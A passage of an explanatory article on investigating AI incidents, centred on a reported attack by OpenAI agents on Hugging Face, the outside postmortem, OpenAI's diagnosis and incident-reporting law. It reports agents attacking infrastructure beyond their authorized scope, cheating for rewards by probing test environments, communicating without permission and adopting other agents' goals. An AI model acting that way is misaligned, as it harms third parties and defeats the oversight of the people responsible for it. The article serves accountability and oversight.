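They did find that the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness, and that some agents recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A missing rule is therefore a less likely explanation here than in Anthropic's tests, where nobody had stated the scope. But OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

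OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the investigators' report. It removed some context about how it had trained the main model and limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In return, they could describe the terms of the arrangement. They state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they mark.

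#### Whether the arrangement was independent

Critics object that OpenAI chose the dates, could edit the result and can decide whether to invite anyone next time. The investigators acknowledge the last problem and wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from allowing such investigations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis.

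The defense is that there would probably have been no outside investigation otherwise. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail. The investigators thanked the company for its openness and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

The published findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that it did not use its editing rights to protect its image. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that he was disappointed by the company's own report and astonished by the outside one. But the most damaging facts may concern training or management, which the investigators weren't there to examine.

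The arrangement was a useful check on what happened, but it did not test OpenAI's diagnosis. The investigators had not seen the company's report before it was published, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

#### OpenAI's diagnosis, unchecked

OpenAI blames four habits: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Its best numbers concern impossible tasks. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The chance of appearing there was therefore about

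(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as high for an unsolved exercise as for any other. This strongly suggests that being stuck led agents to the board. Part of the gap could arise simply because agents that solve an exercise stop working, and so have less time to find it.

OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication and cheating by probing the test environment both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the communication began because it had trained agents to work in teams, and they carried the habit over to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models, one with team exercises and one without, but it reports no such comparison.

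OpenAI explains less about the people involved. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board. OpenAI is still reviewing why they didn't know. Mowshowitz criticizes its report for a lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture.

### METR's proposal

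METR published a proposal for deeper investigations the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fix addresses the cause.

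| What METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None |
| Ideally, retraining without suspect data | None |
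| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The training searches and retraining matter most for diagnosis, because they could test OpenAI's theory about team exercises, but they would also expose the company's most valuable secrets. Deep access is possible, though. Earlier in 2026, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

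The proposal works only if companies agree to it. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their warning that no agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the attack. They would let the body investigate only when clear triggers are met, and would protect some confidential information. Ezell and colleagues also point to aviation, where formal incident reporting helps investigators find root causes and patterns across many accidents.

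Such a body would solve the problem of consent, since a company couldn't choose the questions or the dates. It would still need people who can run experiments on models, and Arnold and Llerena suggest it work with groups like METR.

### What the law requires companies to explain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A report must include the date, why the incident qualifies as critical, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to state a cause, and it exempts the reports from public records requests.

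The definition is also narrow, mostly covering death, injury and catastrophic harm. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, but ChatGPT's flattery and Claude Code's bugs almost certainly don't qualify.

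The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but that requirement doesn't mention causes. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to the incident. The reports go to regulators, not the public.

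Neither law would have required companies to explain most of these incidents publicly. Consumer protection agencies, online safety regulators and courts can demand records, but they usually do so to decide whether someone broke the law. They may close a case without establishing whether a prompt, a reward or a bug caused the incident.

### Early explanations

Companies can fairly reply that people want answers before anyone has them. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still "really trying to understand everything that happened" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report five weeks later. If correcting an early explanation always embarrassed companies, they would publish less or wait longer.

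This reply excuses an early explanation that turns out to be wrong, but not one stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. In July 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It could have disclosed the incidents just as quickly while listing the experiments it had yet to run. The reply also doesn't excuse a company that never follows up. xAI explained the South Africa incident within two days but has apparently never published the instruction it blamed.

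The EU's code of practice sets separate deadlines for reporting an incident and explaining it. Companies file a first report within days and a final one, with the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. If companies published reports on the same schedule, people would learn quickly that something had gone wrong, and companies would not be forced to guess why.

A company can safely take longer to explain an incident only if it preserves the evidence. OpenAI encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it. If OpenAI still has the weights, someone could run the experiments that the investigators couldn't.
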